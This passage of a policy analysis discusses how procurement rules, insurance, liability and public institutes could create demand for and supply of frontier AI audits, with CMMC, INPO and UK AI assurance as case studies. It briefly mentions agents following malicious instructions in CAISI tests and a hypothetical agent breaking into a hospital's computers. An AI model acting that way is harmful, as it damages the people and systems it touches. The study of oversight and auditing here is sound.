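| Date | Authorised assessor firms | Suppliers with a Level 2 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92 | – |
| March 2026 | 103 | 1,074 |
| August 2026 | Over 110 | About 2,000 |

The Pentagon estimated in its rulemaking that about 77,000 companies would need a certificate from a private assessor. Between March and August, assessors certified roughly 200 a month. At that pace, the first round would have taken more than 30 years. That figure overstates the problem a little, because the pace was rising and suppliers would have needed the certificate only when they bid for a new contract that required one. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. Others were less confident.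 *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view that the programme needed thousands of assessors.

GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said that they did not control the supply and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of checking.

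### Suspended in a day

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, suspended Phase II of CMMC. The department's *About CMMC* says that for now contracts may require only self-assessments, though the government will still assess selected suppliers. Officials also had to remove requirements for private assessments from contracts and tenders that already included them, according to Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026).

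Officials justified the suspension by citing the cost of compliance and the limited number of assessors. The Small Business Administration, or SBA (2026), estimated that a small firm would spend about $593,800 to comply if it needed a private assessor and $388,600 if it could assess itself. It also said there were about 100 assessors and more than 120,000 small suppliers.

These figures are a weaker argument against outside assessment than they first appear. About two-thirds of the cost remains when the supplier assesses itself, because most of the money goes on security and paperwork. The 120,000 also includes firms that could have assessed themselves. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* reports that when the Pentagon asked for comments, suppliers often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected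 to the assessors' fees. Still, more than half of respondents supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), and there was a shortage of assessors.

In October, a Pentagon task force set out short- and medium-term steps for reform (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). Hive Systems reports that one option was a narrower restart of Phase II, but the Pentagon had not approved any of the options.

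Some large contractors kept asking for certificates despite the suspension. In April L3Harris Missile Solutions had told suppliers that handle sensitive information to prove their certification by 30 July, and Secureframe found nothing in the suspension that required contractors to drop such demands. A buying rule can therefore keep creating demand for certificates after the government suspends it, at least where large companies have begun to rely on the certificates.

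### Did the certificates improve security?

The Cyber AB argues that nothing can replace outside checks. It has an obvious stake in this, but it also cites its own experience. It had to meet the same 110 requirements as the suppliers, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since technical staff who report a gap may be reporting their own failure to their boss.

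Advisers strongly recommended that the Cyber AB use particular wording and formats to pass the assessment, and the organisation ran some exercises solely to satisfy the assessors. It considers this work out of proportion to the security it gained, most of which it credits to a few measures such as multi-factor login and prompt software updates. A buyer that wants secure suppliers could reasonably test those measures first and ask for fewer documents.

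Instead of requiring outside checks, governments can punish false self-assessments. In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama company, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle claims that it had billed the Navy while failing to meet the security requirements. Pentagon assessors had scored it at −170, on a scale from −203 to 110. The settlement was smaller than the SBA's estimate of what certification costs a small firm. Lawyers' fees and lost contracts add to the penalty, but a supplier that didn't expect to be caught could still find it cheaper to neglect security.

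An AI version of CMMC would avoid its biggest practical problem, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and all of the leading ones can afford an audit. But it could easily repeat another problem, which is slow updates. CMMC still uses a 2020 version of its security standard, although NIST published a new one in May 2024. The Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO that updating courses and exams could take up to a year after the Pentagon adopts the new version. A delay that long would make tests of a frontier model nearly useless, so a buying rule should name the questions an audit must answer and let an expert body update the tests.

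### Buying cloud services and AI

FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, gives the government a stronger role. A cloud company hires an accredited private assessor to test its service's security, but a government agency reads the results and decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment. The assessor checks the service again every year, and the company reports on its security in between. Yearly checks with reporting between them suit AI better than a three-year certificate, because models, like cloud services, change constantly.

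The Cyber AB complains that FedRAMP and CMMC fit together badly. A supplier that stores sensitive files with an outside provider has to work out whether the provider counts as a cloud service, then whether its FedRAMP approval is valid. If the provider has no approval, the supplier must judge whether the provider's security is equivalent. AI buying rules could cause the same confusion if each agency wrote its own, because one model may reach the government through dozens of software companies.

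Existing American buying rules require much less of AI companies than an outside audit. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put terms on accuracy and political neutrality into contracts for language models, and to collect documents such as system cards from vendors. The defence law for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, if possible as an extension of CMMC. Those requirements concern theft and tampering more than whether a model is dangerous, and with CMMC's private assessments suspended, it isn't clear who would check compliance. According to Secureframe, a proposed rule on sensitive information would have nearly all federal contractors attest to their own compliance, with no outside assessor.

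Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. The contract would specify the assurance level, the risks to examine and the auditor's accreditation. For example, a defence ministry might require an AAL-2 audit of the developer's security and its protections against misuse, by an auditor that has no other business with the developer. Terms this specific would rule out the shallow audit in the earlier example.

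The rule could also reach developers that don't sell to the government directly. For example, a hospital software company that wanted a public contract would need to use a model whose developer had passed the audit.

Buying rules work only if the government's business matters enough to the seller. Many defence suppliers depend on the Pentagon, whereas frontier developers have customers all over the world. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer might accept a $1 million audit to get such a contract, but it would probably give up the contract if a bad report could cost it billions elsewhere.

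### How insurers came to pay for safety tests

Fire insurers created demand for electrical safety tests. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. They backed the laboratory he opened the next year, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers wanted to know which wires and fittings started fires, and manufacturers wanted the laboratory's approval because insurers, and later retailers and building inspectors, preferred approved goods. Manufacturers' fees eventually replaced the insurers' support.

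Brundage and colleagues take UL as proof that companies will pay for certification voluntarily if people avoid uncertified products. Electrical fires were common enough for insurers to learn from their claims which products were dangerous, and so to tell whether UL's tests were any good.

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI because its worst accidents are rare. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the plant's owners had only $300 million of property insurance. The accident also damaged public confidence in every other nuclear plant.

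Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Every two years or so, it sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other plants, who watch operators at work, read maintenance records and question managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tells the company what to fix. The grades are confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn one another's results.

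The operators also set up a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover damage to their own plants. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Because the operators own the insurer, each could end up paying for another's accident, which gives them a good reason to want honest reviews of one another.

Safety did improve. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because shutdowns cost operators money and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

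Peer review worked only with the regulator's help at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years in confidential reports that identified real problems, but the company's leaders didn't act decisively until the plant was shut. The commission closed it in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board, and senior executives left the next year.

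AI developers could copy parts of this system, though INPO isn't fully independent, because it inspects its own members. Sharing was easier for nuclear operators. Most had regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by letting a visitor from another utility read their records. OpenAI would have more to lose by letting Anthropic's engineers read its records. An AI version would probably need outside reviewers, with developers sharing only the lessons from incidents.

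### The AI insurance market in 2026

Some insurers want to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding claims over generative AI. Others sell policies made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a specialist firm, began working with Lloyd's insurers in 2025 to cover losses when an AI product works worse than promised. Brundage and colleagues note that under an underwriting standard proposed by the company behind AIUC-1, insurers would also consider whether anyone has audited the underlying model.

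Insurance discounts could indirectly create demand for audits of frontier developers. Suppose a bank pays $2 million a year to insure its AI agents, and the insurer offers a 20% discount if the model's developer has passed an audit. The bank would save $400,000 a year by choosing a model from an audited developer. Fifty customers of the same size would save $20 million a year in total, which could give developers a reason to get audited.

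The discount works only if customers know whether they have cover. Many older policies don't clearly include or exclude AI, so a business may assume it is insured and ignore audits. State regulators often have to approve exclusions, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow them. They also want public buyers to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. A developer would then need a policy to win the contract and might need an audit to get the policy.

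Brundage and colleagues think insurance fits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. One reason is that a single fault in a model can affect all its customers at once.

For example, suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance that its AI agent makes a $500,000 mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $50 million. A yearly premium of $6,000 per business raises $60 million, enough for 120 claims, and the chance of more than that is about 2%. If instead all the businesses use the same model and an update causes the mistake, there is a 1% chance of 10,000 claims in one year. The expected loss is still $50 million, but the insurer now needs $5 billion in reserve.

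Insurers also struggle to set a premium because the chance of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. For a policy that pays $1 billion, the expected yearly loss is $100,000 if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 and $20 million if it is 1 in 50. An insurer will find no customers if it guesses too high and may go bankrupt if it guesses too low. An audit can narrow the range, but insurers have no claims history to check whether AI auditors' opinions predict losses.

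The United States addressed a similar problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, each plant now buys about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the cost up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about anything above that. A similar pool of AI developers would give each one a reason to worry about careless rivals, but it would also leave the public with the largest losses. Press reports in late 2025 put OpenAI's insurance for AI risks at up to $300 million, which is small compared with the damage from a serious epidemic or a large cyberattack.

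### What an audit is worth in court

Liability can make developers care about harm to others even when no customer or insurer asks for an audit. How much they care depends on how a good audit affects their case in court.

Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The enacted law has a much weaker rule, under which an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

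Suppose a model has a 2% yearly chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and a $15 million fix would lower the chance to 0.5%. Without an audit, the victims would win in court 80% of the time. An audit costs $1 million and doesn't require the fix. As evidence it lowers the victims' chance of winning to 60%, and as a strong shield it lowers the chance to 10%. The developer's expected yearly costs are:

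| Legal rule | With the fix | Without the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | $15m + $8m = $23 million | $32 million |
| The audit is evidence | $15m + $6m + $1m = $22 million | $24m + $1m = $25 million |
| The audit is a strong shield | $15m + $1m + $1m = $17 million | $4m + $1m = $5 million |

The developer makes the fix under the first two rules and skips it under the shield, which raises the expected harm from $10 million to $40 million a year. (These numbers are invented too, and a court that heard about the skipped fix would probably be harsher, which strengthens the incentive wherever the court is free to consider it.)

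The shield creates far more demand for audits than using the audit as evidence does, because it saves the developer $18 million a year instead of $1 million. The shield can work well, but that depends on the auditor refusing to certify the model without the fix. The developer would then make the fix, because paying $17 million is still better than paying $23 million.

Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad shield from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make almost everyone worse off. They think a shield is most justified when a customer deliberately misuses a system in a way the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented, even with the best available precautions. This limit seems sensible, because a developer that followed good practice but was outwitted by a highly skilled criminal is much less to blame than one whose own agent broke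 into a hospital's computers.

California's rule could discourage developers from getting audits. If an audit found a problem and the developer ignored it, the audit could help victims in court, so cautious lawyers may advise the company not to get one. Audits under SB 813 are voluntary, so the company is free to take this advice. A court could discourage that by asking why a company with billions of dollars didn't get an audit when its competitors did. Legislators could also give a developer credit for an audit only if it fixed the problems the auditor found.

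The law is also loosely worded, because it makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant without mentioning the audit's result or thoroughness. Judges will have to avoid giving a three-week review the same weight as a year-long audit inside the company.

### Immunity for auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would shield auditors (IVOs) from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft leaves ordinary common-law claims in place, so victims could still sue the developer.

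There is a good argument for giving auditors some protection from liability. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million for examining a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and a court would make the auditor pay 5% of it. The auditor's expected liability is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, which is its whole fee. A small firm couldn't pay $100 million, but a large accounting firm could, so it would have more reason to decline the work. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will turn down the most dangerous systems, where outside checks are most valuable.

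They also worry that a developer might sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt its share price. The draft's immunity, as the summary describes it, covers losses caused by the model and may not cover such a lawsuit. Protecting auditors from developers' lawsuits over good-faith findings seems more urgent than protecting them from victims' lawsuits, because the developer has the money to sue and a reason to do it as soon as the report comes out.

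With full immunity, a careless auditor would mainly have to worry about losing its licence. Legislators could instead make auditors liable only for gross negligence and cap that liability at ten times their fee. The auditor in the example could then lose at most $10 million, which is enough to make it careful but still insurable.

### Comparing the three levers

| Lever | Speed | Reach | Risk of box-ticking |
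|---|---|---|---|
| Buying rules | Can start with the next contract, but officials can suspend them in a day | Developers that want public contracts, and those that supply other contractors | High, because the buyer rarely pays for a false pass |
| Insurance | Slow where there are few past claims | Mostly businesses that use AI, and developers through them | Lower, because the insurer loses money on a bad audit |
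| Liability | A new rule works at once, but lawsuits take years | Any developer with assets to lose | High with a strong shield, lower if courts can question the audit |

Buying rules look like the best place to start. A government can write them without waiting for insurers to collect data or for victims to go to court, and it can begin with a few important contracts while auditors are scarce. It should specify how deep the audit must go, have its own experts repeat part of the work, and avoid relying on the certificate alone. CMMC took six years to reach its first wave of private assessments, then lost its main source of demand in a single announcement. A government that wants auditors to invest should therefore also commit to several years of contracts.

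Insurance can cover more of the everyday risks as claims accumulate. For catastrophes, keeping developers liable matters more than having them insured, though even the richest developer can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Buying rules, insurance and liability would put little pressure on a start-up with no public contracts, little insurance and no assets to lose in a lawsuit. Only a direct legal duty, like the yearly audit in Illinois, would reliably get that company audited before something went wrong.

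## How governments build supply: public institutes, funding and a profession

A legal duty to get an audit works only if competent auditors are available. Nobody publishes a reliable count of the people who could assess a frontier model in depth. The specialised organisations have only a few hundred staff, many of whom do research.

Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and it covered ten developers, five of them in the top tier. With invented staffing figures, the yearly work might be:

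| Work | Staff for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 compliance audits | 6 people for 3 months | 15 person-years |
| 10 adequacy assessments, two for each top-tier developer | 15 people for 4 months | 50 person-years |

Suppose the field has 300 specialists, a third of them are free to audit, and a quarter of those left a developer too recently to qualify. That leaves 75 people for 65 person-years of work, which seems just enough. But if each of the year's ten adequacy assessments needs three experts on biological weapons among its 15 people, the assessments would keep ten such experts busy all year. With only six available, four assessments wouldn't happen on time, however many other auditors were free.

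A government that wants more auditors can train them, pay for their tools, give them work or employ them itself. Britain has tried some of each.

### What Britain's 524 firms do

The UK's AI assurance market had over 524 companies, according to the government's roadmap of September 2025. They employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion (roughly wages plus profits) to the economy in 2024. The government thought this contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall.

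To get there, the market would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, Sue Daley of techUK, a trade association, expects it to grow six-fold over a decade, or only about 20% a year. Neither figure is a safe basis for deciding how many auditors to train.

Most of these firms don't audit frontier models. AI assurance also includes checking whether a bank's lending software treats men and women alike, and selling software for keeping records of AI risks. The roadmap acknowledges that third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market. It also counts 161 assurance firms based in Britain, without explaining how this fits with the 524.

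Nearly all of the 12,500 jobs must be outside frontier AI assurance, because there are so few frontier specialists in the world. The totals can therefore mislead. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), for example, mentions the jobs in the same sentence as Apollo Research, which tests frontier models.

### Why Britain started with people

The roadmap names four things that hold the market back. Buyers can't tell good assurance from bad, firms struggle to find people with the right mix of skills, clients won't hand over the information that assessors need, and too little money goes into new methods.

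The quality of AI assurance is a problem partly because assurers use unproven tools. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. People can already earn certificates in AI assurance, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, so employers have little idea how good they are.

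The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, to study what skills and knowledge AI auditors need. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and not very practical. Auditors who examine a company's governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while those who test its systems need deeper technical knowledge. A single qualification for both would probably be too shallow for the technical auditors.

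The government considered three ways to raise quality:

| Option | What it would tell a buyer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | This auditor has the right skills | Good training barely exists yet |
| Certify processes | This firm's method for, say, bias testing follows a standard | Methods are still changing, and firms combine them differently for each client |
| Accredit firms | This firm is competent and impartial | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

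The roadmap chose people because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Its case against certifying processes is fairly strong. It cites a 2021 survey in which companies reported that certification under the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average. With similar delays, an AI auditor who improved a test in March could still be waiting in December for approval of the new version.

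Its case against accrediting firms is weaker. UKAS was already piloting the accreditation of bodies that certify companies' AI management, so part of the system was under way. An audit also depends heavily on things only the firm controls, such as how it pays its staff and whether it sells consulting to the client, and certifying the firm's employees does not address these.

The roadmap doesn't explain why it left out certification of AI products. It says only that its plans would complement such a scheme if one emerged. The most likely reason is that a certifier would have had no agreed standard to apply, since the roadmap also says it is unclear which standards AI systems should meet.

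### The consortium and the measurement centre

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance profession. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Two independent experts are also members.

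The consortium has an initial term of one year. According to BCS's *AI assurance*, by the end of that year it should have produced a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering people, and a list of the information that assessors need for each kind of work. It will also recommend how to get British qualifications recognised abroad. It hasn't yet decided whether members of the profession should earn a certificate, which shows what someone has learned, or join a register, which can also require them to follow rules of conduct.

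techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) expects the first certification to be for AI auditors. No specialist auditor of frontier models is among the founding members, so the framework may fit corporate AI better than the harder work of finding hidden abilities in a new model. The consortium also has observers and an industry group, led by techUK, through which specialists could still contribute. But the industry group includes companies that build and buy AI, and their interests differ from an auditor's. A developer might prefer a short list of information that auditors may ask for.

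The government also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026. The OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes support for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods. Much of the money seems to have gone to NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory. The official notice for DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records a £10.5 million contract for NPL to run the centre from April 2026 to March 2030, and IT Pro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, £500,000 is left for other organisations.

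Some of the contract may still reach smaller firms. In the programme for its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, held on 10 November, NPL promised to explain future funding opportunities. The centre itself works on defining what a test measures, estimating how uncertain the result is and making results repeatable. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, says it will also bring together regulators, companies and the UK AI Security Institute.

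This is useful work that no audit firm would pay for alone, because its rivals would benefit just as much. NPL is a sensible choice, but the government awarded the contract without a competition, saying that no other supplier could do the job. The contract's targets are also easy to meet. One requires at least three research outputs a year, which NPL could produce without helping any auditors. A better target would be for two separate teams to get the same answer when they use the centre's methods on the same model.

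### What the public institutes do

Governments also employ testers directly. UK AISI, set up in November 2023, tests models before release, attacks their safeguards and does its own research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies. Britain put £100 million into the task force that became the institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

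UK AISI's remit is narrower than a full audit. When the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, a minister told Parliament that it concentrates on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it doesn't decide what counts as bias or discrimination (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST and started with much less money. In 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let it test their models before and after release. In 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a role in some tension with testing the companies that make the technology.

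In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation, but its tests also came too late to keep the models from anyone. The result may well be right, but because CAISI also promotes American interests, it should let another country's testers repeat comparisons like this one.

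### Testing by permission

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over an unreleased model, and this has been a problem almost from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute hadn't been able to test some developers' models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at a summit the year before.

The problem grew in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly would not give the institute their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked the companies to withhold the models until American agencies finished their own reviews.

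The institute got its access back after 17 days. On 12 October the government confirmed that testing of the latest models had begun, following work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). If a developer gives testers four weeks before a release, a 17-day delay leaves them 11 days.

So the institute depends on the goodwill of both the companies and a foreign government. Even though taxpayers fund it, the institute, like METR, has a reason to be tactful if it wants access to the next model.

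In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal access to models and of independent checks on developers' safety claims. The committee of MPs pointed out that the institute isn't a regulator. If the institute's tests suggest that a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, nobody in Britain has a clear power to stop the release.

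The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that an earlier government planned a bill to make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day. No such law exists as of late 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures announced that day were mostly about cyber defence and preparing for incidents.

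Governments have reasons to hesitate over a legal power. Developers currently share some things informally, but under a legal requirement their lawyers might limit sharing to what the law required. Most leading developers are also based in the United States or China. If American officials told a company to withhold a model that British law required it to hand over, the company would probably obey the American officials and launch late in Britain, or not at all.

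But Britain can set conditions on what companies sell there. It could require developers to give the institute the final version of a frontier model, say, three weeks before offering it to British customers. A separate regulator could enforce this, so that the institute's scientists wouldn't have to fine the people they work with. The requirement wouldn't cover a model that a company used only inside its American offices, which is a serious gap, but it would at least make late or missing access a reason to delay a British launch.

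### Helping private auditors or crowding them out

A public institute can make private audits cheaper. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Suppose a new audit firm would otherwise spend $2 million on its own software and expects to do ten audits before replacing it. Using Inspect would save the firm up to $200,000 per audit, which is at least a third of the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit.

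If auditors share software, an error in how it scores answers would affect all of them. For the most dangerous abilities, at least one team should therefore test with different software.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to go further and help decide what British assurance firms must be able to do before they can work on critical infrastructure. UKAS would then certify the firms that qualify, and public buyers could choose from a list of them. This would give firms a clearer reason to invest than a market forecast does. The plan would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and restricting the list to domestic firms could leave very few on it.

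They also say the institute should avoid stretching its technical staff too thinly, for example by becoming a research funder. The UK AI Security Institute already funds some research. It received more than 300 applications for one grant programme and chose 20 projects, each worth up to £200,000. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK led the selection, so the programme probably took less of the institute's scientists' time than running it alone would have. But the grants are for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on from AI risks, and don't directly add auditors.

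Public testing can also reduce demand for private audits. If an independent audit would bring a developer $1.5 million in extra profit from cautious customers and cost $1 million, the developer would buy one. But if the developer can tell customers that a government institute tested its model for free, and that alone brings in $1 million of that profit, a private audit adds only $500,000, which is less than it costs. Customers then get less assurance, because a few weeks of government tests don't cover the developer's security or its internal models.

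The institute could reduce this effect by stating plainly what it didn't examine. A compulsory audit would remove it.

Competition for staff is harder to avoid. A public institute and a private audit firm want the same few people, and developers can usually outbid both. Whether the institute adds to the supply of auditors or reduces it depends on where its staff go next. If it has 100 technical staff who stay for three years on average, about 33 leave each year. If ten of them joined audit firms, a field with 75 available auditors would grow noticeably. If nearly all of them went to developers, the public would be paying to train the companies' safety teams, which has some value but doesn't produce independent auditors.

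The European Union is trying another approach, in which a private consortium led by Capgemini supplies the capacity to assess AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reports that the programme could lead to compulsory technical audits before the most capable models go into use in the EU. A large consultancy like Capgemini can find staff faster than a government department. But it earns money from helping businesses adopt AI, so the EU will need firm rules on which clients the consortium's assessors can have.

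### Singapore's paired tests

Singapore gave testing firms practice on real clients, which British firms mostly lack. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the government, launched a pilot that paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations already using generative AI, in fields such as health care and finance. The foundation published the main lessons that May.

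Each pair had to work out what could go wrong in that particular use. For a hospital tool that summarises patients' notes, testing whether it leaves out an allergy matters more than testing its general medical knowledge. The testers found that suitable test data rarely existed, so people had to write realistic and awkward cases, often with AI's help.

Checking only the final answer was often not enough either. If the summary omits the allergy, the tool may have failed to find the right page, or found it but not used it. Testers who could see the steps in between could tell which. Testers also used AI models to grade answers because human graders couldn't keep up, but they had to compare a sample of those grades with human ones.

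These lessons are sensible, but they come from volunteers, and the pilot had no comparison group to show whether testing made the products safer. It also covered applications rather than the frontier models underneath. Requirements are harder to define for a frontier model, because nobody can write a complete list of what it should never do, whereas a hospital can say what a good summary looks like.

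The format would still suit frontier auditing. A government could pair new audit firms with smaller developers, or have the firms audit an older model that an experienced team had already examined and then compare the findings. Britain's £10.5 million would pay for at least 20 such exercises at the AAL-1 prices that Brundage and colleagues estimate. Britain has put most of its fund into better measurement, which is worthwhile, but practice audits would show sooner which firms can do the work.

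### Whether to certify auditors

BCS has long wanted a register of AI assurance professionals. Its deputy president argued in September 2026 that the AI industry must "professionalise" to give the public confidence (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). BCS sells memberships and qualifications, so it would probably gain from a new profession.

There is still a reasonable case for making AI auditing a profession. A recognised qualification would help buyers, who can't easily judge an auditor's skill. An employee whose boss wants to soften a finding could refuse by pointing to a code of ethics that applies at every firm. People who want to become AI auditors currently have no clear route into the work.

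Lara Groves, a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said when the consortium was launched that the Institute's research found a professionalised sector would help companies show that their AI is trustworthy. The Institute is a core member of the consortium, so this support comes from inside the project. The field is not yet an established profession. According to techUK, it has no agreed skills framework, no clear career path and no professional body to set and uphold standards.

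How much a certificate helps depends on the exam. Say 100 people apply, of whom 40 could audit a frontier developer well:

| Exam | Good auditors who pass | Weak auditors who pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests practical skill | 36 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 67% |
| Tests mostly general knowledge | 36 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 43% |

An employer who picked an applicant at random would get a good auditor 40% of the time, so the general exam is almost no help to that employer. It would still help weak auditors a lot, because they could advertise the certificate. Both exams also reject four good auditors, which matters in a field this small, and some of the best researchers may not bother to apply. At first, then, certification should help buyers choose auditors, but the law should not require it for doing an audit.

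Certifying auditors also does little about their financial conflicts of interest. The Arthur Andersen partners who handled Enron's accounts were fully qualified and worked under a professional code. An auditor who signs a false report can be struck off the register, but only if an inspector finds the falsehood and the profession is willing to punish a colleague. The consortium's code will be voluntary, so an auditor who expected to be disciplined could leave the register and keep working, unless clients insisted on registration.

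Supervised experience would probably reveal more about a trainee auditor's ability than a written exam. Trainees could log time on real audits under someone who has led several, as trainee pilots log flight hours. If each of the 20 audits and assessments in the FRONTIER Act example took on two trainees, about 40 people a year would gain that experience, which could soon ease the shortage. Developers may resist because each trainee is another person who sees their secrets.
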